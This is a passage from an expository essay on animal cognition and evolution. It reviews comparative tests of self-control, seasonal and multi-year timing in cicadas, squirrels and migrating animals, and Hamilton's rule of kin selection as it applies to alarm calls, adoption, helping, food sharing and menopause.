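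Body size is a possible confounder here too. MacLean and colleagues used the AIC, a score for how well a statistical model fits the data, to compare brain volume with body mass as predictors of self-control. The difference in AIC was 0.77 across all species, below the usual threshold of 2, and 3.12 among primates. These differences correspond to odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of brain volume across all species and nearly 5 to 1 among primates. This is modest evidence that brain volume matters independently of body mass, at least in primates.

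The combined score also rose with the measure of G that Reader's team built from field reports. This comparison is a better test than one with brain size because both measures are based on behaviour. Using field reports also avoids the problem that Deaner's laboratory tests overlap with self-control. So among primates, the species that seem more intelligent in the wild show more self-control in these tasks.

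Holding back for a moment doesn't require looking ahead, though. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, argues that neither task measures self-control, which he defines as choosing the better of two things the animal wants, even though it takes longer or more effort to get. The cylinder contains only one piece of food, which the animal can have at once. If it bumps into the plastic, it can still go round to the end, so getting it right saves a few seconds at most. An animal that can't think even a minute ahead could score 100%. Beran thinks Stevens's wait times are better evidence of how self-control evolved, and he is surely right that they bear more directly on the question of time.

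### Crows, tits and parrots

Only seven of the 36 species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three more, all in the crow family. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, then tested great tits, which weigh about 18 grams. The table shows the results of both studies alongside some from the original study.

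| Species | Correct on cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Brown capuchin | 96% | 67 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Great tit | 80% | 0.4 |
| Zebra finch | 52% | 0.4 |
| Song sparrow | 27% | 1.1 |

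Absolute brain volume can't explain these scores across birds and mammals. Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, even though a jackdaw's brain is about a ninetieth the size of a gorilla's. Among the ten bird species with results in 2016, those with larger brains tended to score higher. But great tits, which were tested later, scored higher than song sparrows even though their brains are less than half the size of a song sparrow's.

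The great tits' scores also depended on whether they were used to a transparent tube, which is a problem for the task. The 80% in the table comes from birds that had one in their home cage from two days before training began. Birds without one scored 61%, and a flat transparent wall in the cage made no difference. The difference of 19 percentage points is about the gap between a macaque and a chimpanzee. MacLean and colleagues found no link between scores and earlier experience of cognitive tests, but an animal can have taken many such tests without seeing a transparent tube.

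Parrots did surprisingly badly. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) tested 38 parrots of four species in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, and the birds averaged 45%. Parrots' brains are at least as large as those of crows, with neurons packed about as densely, so neuron counts don't explain the low scores either. Curiosity may have caused some of the errors. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food, great green macaws' score rose from 59% to 77%, although African greys' rose only from 34% to 35%. The parrots were used to transparent panels, but those panels were flat, and experience with flat panels didn't help great tits.

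African greys did worse on the cylinder task than two of the macaw species and about as badly as the third, but they waited longer than all three in a test that Brucks and colleagues gave the same four species. If a species' cylinder score doesn't predict its patience even among parrots, it is a poor guide to how far ahead the species plans.

### Do the tests measure one ability?

Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that tests of inhibition often disagree. In a reanalysis of MacLean's study, individual animals' scores on the two tasks did not correlate, although the species averages did. Great apes score close to 100% on both tasks but only 24% on the swing-door test, in which pushing the door in front of the food knocks the food out of reach, so the animal has to open the other door.

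Part of the disagreement may come from unreliable tests. Australian magpies had similar scores as juveniles and later as adults, but North Island robins' scores on the cylinder task were not consistent over a year. Samples are also small, with a median of 12 animals per test and seven for great apes. Noisy scores weaken correlations even when two tests measure the same thing, so Loyant and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that inhibition is several abilities. Training also affects scores. New Caledonian crows that had learned to follow a human hand with their eyes did better on the A-not-B task than untrained crows, and about as well as primates.

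Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, think self-control tests measure at least two abilities. They reanalysed five tests that Federica Amici and colleagues had given to seven primate species, looking for tests on which the same species did well. The A-not-B task grouped with a test of waiting for a larger reward. The swing-door test grouped with two others. In one, the animal had to skip the middle cup of three, and in the other it had to reach through a hole to one side of the food. Dunbar and Shultz argue that these three tests depend on understanding cause and effect, and they put the cylinder task in the same class. Seven species are very few for sorting five tests into groups. But if the grouping is right, the A-not-B task has more to do with patience than Beran allows, and the cylinder task has less.

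### Groups or food?

Dunbar and Shultz believe that monkeys and apes evolved self-control to hold their groups together. An animal in a stable group has to stop feeding when its companions rest, or it will lose them, and it has to restrain its temper, or the group may split. In their analysis, scores on the A-not-B task and wait times correlated with group size and the distance a group travels each day, but not with the amount of fruit in the diet or the size of the home range.

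Stevens and MacLean's team had both found no clear effect of group size. The disagreement comes partly from Dunbar and Shultz's use of principal components analysis, which finds sets of variables that rise and fall together. They left out body and brain size, so if larger primates both wait longer and travel further in a day, the analysis would group waiting with travel even if neither affected the other. Their home-range result is also hard to reconcile with Stevens's, where home range rose closely with body size and therefore with patience. Dunbar and Shultz compiled their own home-range figures, so one of the two data sets may be misleading.

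Dunbar and Shultz's claim that only monkeys and apes pass is based mainly on MacLean's A-not-B results, where no other group scored reliably above chance. They connect this with the frontal pole, a part of the brain found only in monkeys and apes, though not in marmosets or tamarins. But the other groups included only one species of rodent, one elephant and three or four birds. The average of a single species can't show what rodents in general can do, and a failure to beat chance in three or four birds is weak evidence about birds in general. The trained crows are a direct counterexample. Dunbar and Shultz also define strategic self-control as giving up something now for something better later, and the carrion crow that waited ten minutes for better food meets that definition.

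Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for common descent, on the grounds that earlier studies had found that doing so made no difference. But MacLean and colleagues found in most of their analyses that closely related species had more similar scores. Dunbar and Shultz got the same result when they used averages for each genus, which helps a little, but chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans still count as three separate cases despite being closely related.

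Elephants don't fit the social account well, since they form lasting bonds but fail the A-not-B task. Dunbar and Shultz suggest that elephants fail because their groups keep splitting and merging, so they don't need to keep a large group together. But chimpanzee groups also split and merge, and chimpanzees are among the best performers. Amici's team drew the opposite conclusion from the same five tests. Primates in fluid groups did better, perhaps because they have to reassess their companions at every reunion. These two social explanations lead to opposite predictions about which species should be patient.

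Explanations based on food have a clearer link to waiting. Gum-eating marmosets wait longer than insect-eating tamarins, as described earlier. Chimpanzees hunt far more often than bonobos, and Stevens cites field data in which a hunt took 21 minutes on average from start to capture. De Petrillo and Rosati (2019), in *Ecological rationality*, add capuchins, which are only distantly related to chimpanzees but also hunt and work hard to extract hidden food. Both species tolerate long delays and prefer risky rewards to safe ones. When distant relatives evolve the same traits separately, shared ancestry can't explain the similarity, so this comparison is stronger evidence than one between close relatives. However, the comparison depends on which of the two capuchin wait times is right.

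In MacLean's study, the number of kinds of food a primate species eats also predicted its combined score, and did so better than brain volume. But this pattern doesn't hold everywhere. African greys eat a wide range of foods and wait longer than two macaw species with specialised diets, but they also wait longer than the blue-headed macaw, another generalist. Individual pheasants that did badly on detour and cylinder tasks ate a wider range of foods than those that did well.

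### How much is left for intelligence?

Stevens's composite accounts for about 72% of the variation in wait times, but no one knows how much of that is due to intelligence. The other 28% includes any effect of intelligence beyond body size and the traits that go with it. It also includes the effects of diet, social life, differences in procedure and measurement error, which the two capuchin results suggest are large. Relative brain size alone accounts for less than 1% of the variation in Stevens's data.

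In primates, brain volume and dietary breadth together account for 80% of the variation in the combined inhibition score. MacLean and colleagues report that brain volume explains 28% of the variation that dietary breadth leaves unexplained. This implies that diet alone accounts for about 72% of the total and that brain volume adds about 8 percentage points. If we attribute to brain volume all the variation that it and diet both explain, its share rises to half or more. Either attribution is defensible, because a varied diet might favour intelligence, or intelligent animals might be better at finding new things to eat.

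Comparing species of similar size would help show whether intelligence affects patience. Brown capuchins weigh about as much as the lemurs in Stevens's sample, but they use tools and are much better at solving problems. One study found that capuchins wait 81 seconds, about five times as long as the lemurs, a large difference that intelligence could help explain. The other found that they wait only 22 seconds, which leaves little to explain. Even the longer wait would not show that intelligence is the cause, since capuchins also get their food in ways that reward patience. A better test would be to give the same waiting task to closely related species that match in size and diet but differ in how well they solve problems.

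## Can behaviour be fitted to the distant future without foresight?

Among the animals discussed so far, the longest planning horizon with good evidence is about a day, in an ape. Yet periodical cicadas spend 13 or 17 years underground and then come up within days of one another. Ground squirrels fatten months before food runs out, and monarch butterflies fly to Mexican forests that their great-grandparents left in spring. As with food-storing birds, the behaviour of these animals suits a distant future that they may have no notion of.

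### Counting to seventeen

Young cicadas live in the soil of the eastern United States and suck watery xylem sap from tree roots. The adults live for only a few weeks and do little to escape predators, but so many emerge together that predators can't eat them all. Simon, Cooley and colleagues (2022) report in *Advances in the Evolution and Ecology of 13- and 17-Year Periodical Cicadas* that cicadas emerging in the wrong year usually die before they can reproduce.

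Karban, Black and Weinbaum (2000), in *How 17-year cicadas keep track of time*, tested whether the nymphs count years or the trees' annual cycles. According to Discover's *Tree-Sucking Clock-Watchers*, Karban dug up 15-year-old nymphs and, in a climate-controlled room, attached them to the roots of peach trees he had manipulated to blossom twice a year. The cicadas emerged a year early, after 16 years but 17 cycles of the trees.

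The signal is probably in the sap, which briefly becomes richer in amino acids when a tree buds and blossoms. Researchers don't know how a nymph stores the count, the ecologist Martha Weiss told Scientific American in *Periodical Cicadas Emerge Every 13 or 17 Years*.

Nymphs grow at very different rates, so they can't be keeping count just by growing until they are ready. Simon and colleagues describe a survey in Connecticut in which researchers dug up about 100 nymphs every year for 17 years. Some nymphs reached the last juvenile stage years before others, so the fast growers must wait to emerge.

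Sota (2022), in *Life-cycle control of 13- and 17-year periodical cicadas*, proposed a mechanism that would delay the cicadas' emergence. A nymph has to reach a critical weight before it can become an adult, but its weight can trigger the change only every fourth year. If it is heavy enough then, it emerges the following spring.

| Age at critical weight | Age at next check | Age at emergence |
|---|---|---|
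| 8 or younger | 8 | 9 |
| 9–12 | 12 | 13 |
| 13–16 | 16 | 17 |
| 17–20 | 20 | 21 |

On this hypothesis, 13-year cicadas differ from 17-year cicadas mainly in growing faster, so most of them pass the check at age 12. The hypothesis also explains why cicadas that miss their year are often four years out. Of 839 historical records from Ohio, 22 were of cicadas that emerged four years early. Another seven were of cicadas that emerged one year late, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

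Trees alone can't supply a four-year signal, because their cycle is annual and cicadas in different places emerge in different years. Sota therefore suggests an internal clock that uses the yearly cycle as its unit, perhaps through chemical changes to DNA that return to their starting point after four years. This would fit Karban's result if each flush of sap advanced the clock by one year.

Kyoto University's *Making the weight in four years* (2025) reports that Sota and his colleagues have since tested the idea by digging up nymphs aged 11 to 16. A nymph's eyes turn from white to red when it is going to emerge the next spring. Almost all the 16-year-olds had red eyes, and so did a small proportion of the 12-year-olds, which were heavier than the white-eyed nymphs of their age. At other ages, even heavy nymphs almost always had white eyes. This is good evidence for the checks, because if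 nymphs simply grew until they reached a threshold, red eyes would have appeared at every age. But the sample covered only two check years, and the clock remains unexplained.

Whatever the exact mechanism, a cicada nymph needs only to count years, reach a certain weight and respond to sap. It can do this without representing predators, other cicadas or the summer when it will emerge.

### Fattening for winter

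Golden-mantled ground squirrels live off their fat during months of hibernation. In the 1950s, Eric Pengelley and Kenneth Fisher kept some at a constant temperature with 12 hours of light every day. The squirrels still fattened, hibernated and woke on a cycle somewhat shorter than a year. Chipmunks, alpine marmots and bears also keep a roughly yearly rhythm under constant conditions, according to *Spontaneous recurrence of a summer-like diel rhythm in the body temperature*.

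A clock that runs fast would eventually make a wild squirrel fatten in the wrong season, so something must correct it. *Photic Entrainment Of Circannual Rhythms In Goldenmantled Ground Squirrels* (2000) describes a three-year experiment with females kept under lights that copied the natural changes in day length. Some had no pineal gland, which tracks day length for the body by releasing the hormone melatonin at night. All the squirrels had cycles of weight and fertility, but only those with a pineal gland kept to 365 days. In the second and third years, the others' weight cycles were shorter than a year and varied more between squirrels.

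The squirrels also defend whatever weight suits the time of year. Nicholas Mrosovsky and Fisher withheld food from squirrels during the season in which they normally lose weight. When the food came back, the squirrels returned to the weight they would have reached by then anyway, which was lower than their weight before the fast. Mrosovsky called this kind of regulation *rheostasis*. Wood (2025) explains in *Perspective* that the body resists disturbances, but the level it defends changes.

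Djungarian hamsters, which lose weight for the winter, have a seasonal timer that researchers can alter. For *Hypothalamic deiodinase type-3 establishes the period of circannual interval timing in mammals* (2026), Stewart, Liddle and colleagues moved hamsters from long days to short ones. After 12 weeks the hamsters were eating 30% less, and their coats were turning white. After 20 weeks they began to regain weight, and by week 28 they had their summer coats again, although the days had stayed short throughout.

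Stewart and colleagues then disrupted the gene *Dio3* in the hamsters' brains, which shortened the weight cycle by about a sixth. The comparison included few animals, but it suggests that the hamsters' preparation for spring follows a chemical timer. In another experiment, the team withheld food for 16 hours. A gene involved in short-term hunger became more active, while one that helps keep winter weight low did not respond. The hamsters therefore seem to handle a missed meal and the coming season through separate pathways, neither of which requires an idea of spring.

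### Inherited headings and learned maps

Many migrating birds also have a yearly clock, but they need a direction to fly as well as a time to leave. In October 2022, a bar-tailed godwit about five months old flew roughly 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without landing. It had never made the journey before, though it may have flown with other birds.

Andreas Helbig showed in 1991 that birds can inherit a direction. Blackcaps, a kind of European warbler, migrate southwest from western Germany and southeast from eastern Austria. Helbig crossed birds from the two populations and raised the young by hand. In autumn, the young birds tried to fly in a direction between those of their parents, which they couldn't have learned from either parent.

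A bird that follows only a heading will reach its usual winter home only if it starts from the usual place. In the 1950s, Albert Perdeck caught more than 11,000 starlings migrating through the Netherlands and released them in Switzerland. The adults tended to turn northwest, towards their usual winter home around the English Channel. The young birds, on their first migration, kept roughly to their original direction and ended up in southern France and Spain. Apparently only the adults knew where their destination was, and the young birds were just following a direction.

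Theunis Piersma and colleagues questioned this standard interpretation in 2020. Starlings are very sociable, and the young birds could have joined Swiss starlings that were already flying that way. Helbig's hand-raised blackcaps are therefore better evidence that a heading can be inherited, though Perdeck's adults still show that experienced birds can correct for a large displacement.

Monarch butterflies don't appear to make that correction. No monarch completes the yearly circuit. The autumn generation flies from the northern United States and Canada to central Mexico, spends the winter there and starts back in spring. Its descendants continue north over two or three more generations, and the last generation migrates to Mexico.

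In 2013, Henrik Mouritsen and colleagues caught autumn monarchs in Ontario and tethered them in a device that recorded which way they tried to fly. They headed southwest, roughly towards Mexico. The team then took monarchs about 2,500 kilometres west to Calgary, where they should have turned southeast to reach Mexico, but they kept heading west or southwest. Mountains and coastlines may help funnel wild monarchs towards their destination.

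The signal to turn back also seems simple. In the same year, Patrick Guerra and Steven Reppert kept autumn monarchs in the cold for 24 days, and the butterflies then tried to fly north. Monarchs that had not been chilled still headed south. A few cold weeks are enough to reverse a monarch's heading, so it need not know that it has reached Mexico or that spring is coming.

### How past winters prepare an animal for the next one

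Natural selection can fit behaviour to the future because the future often resembles the past. Suppose one squirrel in a thousand inherits a tendency to fatten when the days get shorter, and this doubles its chance of surviving the winter. If the squirrels are otherwise alike and the young take after their parents, the ratio of fatteners to others doubles every year. After ten winters it has risen about a thousandfold, so about half the squirrels are fatteners. None of them had to work out that short days mean hunger later.

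Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, use teeth to illustrate how selection can favour a delayed benefit. A young male monkey could defend himself better with adult canines, but older males treat any male that has them as a rival, so his come in late. This delay, which results from selection rather than the monkey's own choice, gives up some protection now to avoid a dangerous fight.

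Their model is more general and doesn't simulate teeth. It places 500 organisms on a line with two peaks, and those nearer a peak are more likely to survive and reproduce. Offspring land close to their parents, so the population moves gradually. To reach the further peak, the population has to pass over the nearer one and give up the benefits there. When the further peak was twice as far away as the nearer one, it had to be about 1.5 to 2.5 times as high to attract the population. At three or four times the distance, it had to be up to 20 times as high.

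Villmoare and colleagues then made the further peak uncertain, so that it was sometimes missing. Without this uncertainty, populations could reach a peak four times as far away as the nearer one, which was about the limit of the simulation. With the greatest uncertainty, they could reach a peak only 1.4 times as far away as the nearer one, even when it was 20 times as high.

The distances don't translate into years, because the line that stands for time is also the line along which the population evolves. A more distant peak therefore means more evolutionary change as well as a longer wait. The result about reliability is more useful, since it suggests that inherited preparation should reach furthest where the future is most regular, as with the return of winter. It may also explain why growth can follow a schedule of many years, since the body has some control over its own development but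 none over the weather. Cicadas even create some of the regularity they depend on, because emerging in year 17 benefits a cicada only if the others emerge then too.

### What happens when something goes wrong?

An animal pursuing a goal should change what it does when something gets in the way. The digger wasp *Sphex* became the standard example of an animal that doesn't. The female stocks a burrow with paralysed crickets, which her larvae eat after she has sealed it. She drags each cricket to the entrance, goes inside alone as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving a cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went inside alone again, and she did this each of the 40 or so times he moved it.

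Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the wasp famous as an automaton. But in *The Sphex Story* (2013), Fred Keijzer found that the usual story leaves out half of the original observations. Fabre also tested wasps from another colony, and after two or three repetitions they stopped checking and dragged the cricket straight in. Later experiments also gave mixed results. The wasps are evidently less rigid than the story suggests, and we can't judge from one repeated step how flexible the rest of an animal's behaviour is.

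Ground squirrels make up for missed meals and for an internal clock that runs fast, but they continue to prepare for winter in a laboratory where winter never comes. Cicada nymphs compensate for uneven growth by waiting, but an extra flush of sap makes them emerge a year early, when few other cicadas would be out in the wild. They also cannot cope when their trees are felled. In the University of Iowa's *Iowa biologists find the insects cannot recover when old-growth forests are removed*, the biologist Andrew Forbes says that the nymphs lose their food and die, and that cicadas might take hundreds of years to return.

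These animals correct disturbances that their ancestors must have met many times, since squirrels have always had bad weeks and nymphs have always grown at different rates. Selection can produce these corrections in the same way it produces the schedule, so even a behaviour that recovers from disturbance needn't involve a represented goal.

### Which goals count?

Levin's group hasn't settled whether an agent has to represent its goals, and these animals pose a problem for either answer. If control-loop goals count, a squirrel's reach in time is about a year. Day length pulls its yearly cycle back to 365 days, so its body regulates the schedule as well as its current weight. If Sota is right, the cicada's reach is at least four years, since fast-growing nymphs can wait that long for a check. Apes would have long reaches too, because their bodies also develop on a schedule. Reach would then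 depend largely on lifespan and season, and would be a poor guide to which animals are better at solving problems.

If only represented goals count, the cicada's 17 years no longer matter. But then an animal's light cone reaches far only if the animal can model a distant state and act on it now, which is planning. Researchers would have to establish how far ahead an animal plans before they could draw its cone, so the cone could not measure that ability independently. They could still test whether animals that plan further ahead are also better at problems that involve no planning, but the result would be about planning, and the cone would add nothing to it.

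Levin's best reply is that the boundary depends on how flexibly an animal can pursue a goal when it meets an obstacle its ancestors never faced. This fits the definition of intelligence that he and Resnik take from William James, reaching the same goal by different means. An animal's reach would then be the longest interval over which it can find a new way around such an obstacle to bring about an outcome, even if it doesn't picture that outcome. Cicadas would have a short reach by this standard, because they can't adjust their long schedule to a felled tree or a second spring.

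Perdeck's adult starlings might do better, since they headed for a place hundreds of kilometres away after being moved by aeroplane. But storms have always blown migrants off course, so the disturbance may be less novel than it seems. The flatworm that grows a new head in barium chloride is a harder case. Its ancestors probably never encountered the chemical, and its tissues take 37 days to overcome it, far longer than any ape's known planning horizon. Levin could answer that each step in those 37 days may respond only to the present state of the tissue. If so, a pursuit can last longer than its reach, and showing a long reach requires evidence that an early step changed because of an obstacle still to come.

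This version of the claim is the most defensible, but it is partly circular because its definition of reach already includes flexibility. It also requires much the same kind of evidence as the tests of tool saving. A suitable test might be to let a ground squirrel learn that one burrow floods every midwinter, then see whether it chooses another while the ground is still dry.

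## Does genetic relatedness set the limits of whom animals help?

If care widens with intelligence, as Doctor and colleagues suggest, more intelligent species should put more effort into helping unrelated companions. Evolutionary biologists have an older explanation of who helps whom, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. In it, helping depends on how closely the two animals are related, how much the recipient gains and how much the helper loses, but not on how intelligent either animal is.

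### Hamilton's rule

A gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread by natural selection even if helpers have fewer offspring of their own, because the relatives that benefit often carry the same gene. Suppose a fraction p of a population carries a gene for helping a certain kind of relative. Each act of help reduces the helper's offspring by C and increases the recipient's by B. For simplicity, assume that each animal has one parent and carries the gene if that parent did.

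1. The helper is a carrier, so the C offspring it gives up would all have been carriers.
2. The recipient has a chance r, its relatedness to the helper, of having inherited the gene from an ancestor they share. Otherwise it is like any other member of the population and has a chance p. Its total chance of being a carrier is r + (1 − r)p.
3. Each act therefore changes the number of carriers by B × [r + (1 − r)p] − C.
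4. The population as a whole grows by B − C. The gene keeps its share if a fraction p of that growth consists of carriers, which is p × (B − C).
5. The gene becomes more common if the amount in step 3 is larger than the amount in step 4. The difference is (1 − p) × (rB − C), which is positive whenever **rB > C**.

The table applies this to an act that leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more, when 10% of the population carries the gene. Each act adds two animals to the population, so the gene's share rises only if the act adds more than 0.2 carriers (10% of two).

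| Recipient | r | Chance of being a carrier | Change in carriers | Benefit needed for each offspring given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 0.5 | 55% | +0.65 | more than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 0.25 | 33% | −0.03 | more than 4 |
| Cousin | 0.125 | 21% | −0.36 | more than 8 |
| Stranger | 0 | 10% | −0.70 | no benefit is enough |

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would give his life for two brothers or eight cousins, though saving exactly that many would not make his genes more common. Strangers also share most of their DNA, but a gene that everyone carries can't become more common, so only sharing beyond the population average counts.

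In bees, ants and wasps, males hatch from unfertilised eggs and have one set of genes, so all of a male's sperm are identical. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they inherit from their father and, on average, half of those they inherit from their mother. Their relatedness is 0.75, compared with 0.5 between a mother and her daughter. A worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25, so if she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, the average is 0.5. In that case, the high relatedness between sisters does not explain why workers raise them instead of having daughters. If the queen mates with n males that father equal shares of the colony, relatedness between sisters falls to 0.25 + 0.5/n, or 0.30 with ten males. Termites also live in elaborate colonies, although both sexes have two sets of genes.

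Monogamy may matter more than this quirk. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) notes that the most complex insect societies seem to have evolved from ancestors that mated for life with one partner. In such a family, a worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as she would be to her own young, so natural selection favours raising siblings if doing so has even a small advantage.

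Hamilton's rule predicts that two species with the same r, B and C should be equally ready to make sacrifices, even if one is much more intelligent. Intelligence could still have an indirect effect, because a clever animal might give more useful help, which raises B, or be better at telling its relatives from strangers. The rule applies only to help that leaves the helper worse off over its lifetime. If the recipient later returns the favour, the helper may gain overall, and the two need not be related.

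### Squirrels and tits

Belding's ground squirrels call repeatedly when a weasel, coyote or other predatory mammal approaches. For *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls* (1977), Paul Sherman and his assistants watched marked squirrels in California's Sierra Nevada for 3,082 hours and saw 102 such approaches. Predators stalked or chased 13% of the squirrels that called and 5% of those that stayed silent, so calling appears to be dangerous.

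Among the squirrels Sherman studied, daughters settle near their mothers while sons move away, so females have more relatives to warn. When only females were present, at least one called in 40 of 47 encounters, compared with 4 of 22 when only males were present. Breeding females with a living mother or sister but no living descendants called 13 times out of 18, compared with 3 out of 17 for breeding females with no known living relatives. These rates are unstable, because females with no known relatives called 14 times out of 19 in another of Sherman's comparisons. He also didn't measure how many relatives the calls saved, so his study is evidence that the squirrels favour kin, but not that the benefits of calling outweigh the risks. Alarm calls don't always favour kin beyond offspring. In yellow-bellied marmots, mothers with newly emerged pups call the most, and relatedness to other animals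 nearby makes no detectable difference.

*Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) estimated all three terms of Hamilton's rule. Red squirrels in the Yukon live alone and defend their territories all year. In 19 years and 2,230 litters, the researchers recorded five adoptions, each of a single orphan by a female relative. Another 29 litters lost their mother when a nursing female lived near enough to adopt, but none were adopted. Only two of those 29 litters had a relative nearby.

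The benefit of adoption was the orphan's chance of surviving until spring, and the harm was lower survival among the female's own young, since pups in larger litters survive less often. The table shows the seven cases in which a relative could have adopted an orphan.

| Female's own litter | Relatedness to orphan | rB − C | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lost her own young) | 0.25 | +0.0882 | yes |
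| 0 (lost her own young) | 0.125 | +0.0441 | yes |
| 4 | 0.368 | +0.0079 | yes |
| 2 (two females) | 0.125 | +0.0002 | yes |
| 3 (two females) | 0.125 | −0.0217 | no |

The rule correctly predicts all seven cases, but some only by a narrow margin. The two females with litters of two gained almost nothing by this calculation, and a slightly larger effect of litter size on survival would have turned their gain into a loss. Most of the relatedness figures are minimums, because the family trees included only mothers. If the two females that didn't adopt were related to the orphans by more than about 0.21, the rule would have wrongly predicted that they would adopt. The evidence for a preference for relatives is stronger, since no female adopted an orphan from any of the 27 litters without a relative nearby.

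Long-tailed tits allow a more detailed calculation because many of them lose their nests to predators, and some of these birds then help feed another pair's chicks. Hatchwell and colleagues used records from a population near Sheffield that they had studied since 1994. They counted only male offspring because most young females leave the area.

- **Benefit to the chicks:** one helper's feeding adds about 0.292 young males to the next year's breeding population. The helper's average relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so this is worth 0.0467.
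- **Benefit to the father:** he works less and is more likely to survive and breed again, which adds another 0.0012.
- **Cost to the helper:** helping lowers its chance of surviving to the next season by 23 percentage points. At 0.26 male offspring per year and a relatedness of 0.48 to its own brood, this costs 0.0287.

The total benefit, 0.0479, is 67% more than the cost. But the 95% confidence interval for the extra young males is wide, from 0.11 to 0.53, and at the low end the benefit would be about 0.019, less than the cost.

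Hatchwell and colleagues also had to infer the cost of helping, because helpers survived at least as often as other failed breeders. The survival rate was 56% for helpers, but only 24% for birds that had a relative to help and didn't. The researchers concluded that these non-helpers were in poor condition, and estimated that 79% of the helpers would have survived if they hadn't helped. This is a big assumption, but with the other figures unchanged, the cost would exceed the benefit only if more than about 94% of the helpers would otherwise have survived.

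### Returning a favour

Common vampire bats can't go long without blood, and a bat that has fed often regurgitates some for a hungry roost-mate. Carter and Wilkinson, in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, tested whether the bats were favouring relatives or returning favours. Over two years, they kept 20 captive bats from food one at a time, then returned each hungry bat to the group. How much food one bat gave another depended mostly on how much that bat had given it before, a factor 8.5 times as important as relatedness. About 64% of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if kinship made no difference.

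The bats in this experiment had lived together for years, which isn't true of all the bats in a wild roost. Carter and Wilkinson report in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (2013) that 95% of the sharing observed in the wild was between close relatives, mostly mothers feeding their pups. Only one of the 21 other cases with a known relationship involved unrelated bats. Wild bats may form most of their lasting bonds with relatives, so kinship would predict sharing in the wild even if past help matters more once two bats know each other.

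Unfamiliar vampire bats can become food-sharing partners, but it takes time. Five females caught at sites 20 to 90 kilometres apart shared no food during several weeks together, though they groomed one another more and more. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) introduced unfamiliar bats, and a few pairs began to share food after grooming each other increasingly often. Relatedness seems to matter more when helping is frightening. In *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017) trapped a bat at a lit spot on the cage floor, so donors had to leave their roost to feed it. The donors favoured relatives more strongly under these conditions, as Hamilton's rule predicts when helping is riskier for the donor.

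Intelligence could widen an animal's scope of concern by letting it help those that have helped it before, which requires recognising partners and keeping some record of how they have treated it. Vampire bats have unusually large brains for bats, and Carter and Wilkinson suggest that complex social bonds could help explain this. But one species is weak evidence, and no one had shown by 2013 that a bat stops feeding a partner that can't repay it. The memory required may also be modest, perhaps just a growing attachment to bats it has had good experiences with.

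### Mothers and grandmothers

Some killer whales off the Pacific coast of North America live in fish-eating family groups, where mothers share their catch with adult sons. According to Science News' *Orca moms baby their adult sons. That favoritism pays off — eventually*, having a son cuts a mother's yearly chance of weaning another calf by about half. The effect doesn't shrink as the son grows up. Mothers don't do the same for adult daughters, probably because a daughter's calves stay in the group and compete for its food, while a son's calves grow up in other groups.

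*The high price of motherhood in Northern Resident killer whales* (2026) found that in another population nearby, mothers with more living offspring were in worse physical condition, but sons did not seem to affect their condition more than daughters did. The two studies measured different things, since a mother can lose condition without losing a calf. Both suggest that caring for grown offspring is a burden on mothers.

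Female killer whales can live for decades after their last calf, which is very rare among mammals. *The evolution of menopause in toothed whales* (Ellis, Franks and colleagues, 2024) found that menopause has evolved at least four times in this group. The five species that have it live about 40 years longer than other toothed whales of the same size, but they don't stop breeding any earlier. Selection therefore seems to have lengthened their lives without lengthening the breeding period.

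Hamilton's rule helps explain why. An old female that can no longer breed gives up little by helping a grandchild, so C is small and a relatedness of 0.25 can be enough. If she kept breeding, her calves would compete with those of her younger relatives. Ellis and colleagues calculate that females in species with menopause overlap with their grandchildren for nearly three times as long, relative to the age at which they mature. But any increase in lifespan would lengthen that overlap, so it shows only that grandmothers have more opportunity to help. *Postreproductive killer whale grandmothers improve the survival of their grandoffspring* provides more direct evidence, finding that young whales survive better with a living grandmother, especially one that has stopped breeding.

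A grandmother whale's help may benefit her genes for decades, but she can share a salmon with the whale beside her without thinking decades ahead. Intelligence, long life and close family ties are not enough to produce menopause. Elephants have all three, yet *The evolution of menopause in cetaceans and humans* notes that they can breed into their sixties.

### How animals recognise their relatives

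Animals can't see one another's genes, so they rely on cues such as a shared nest, a familiar smell or a familiar voice. Hamilton's rule can explain why a habit of responding to a cue became common, but it doesn't describe what the animal knows or wants. A mother may care about her pup for its own sake, without caring whether it has offspring of its own.

Long-tailed tits learn their relatives' calls while growing up and, given a choice, prefer to help at a relative's nest. Even so, a substantial minority of helpers feed unrelated chicks, apparently without gaining anything. Hatchwell and colleagues argue that this is still compatible with kin selection, the process by which genes spread through their effects on relatives. If helping brings large benefits on average, selection may put little pressure on the birds to avoid such mistakes.

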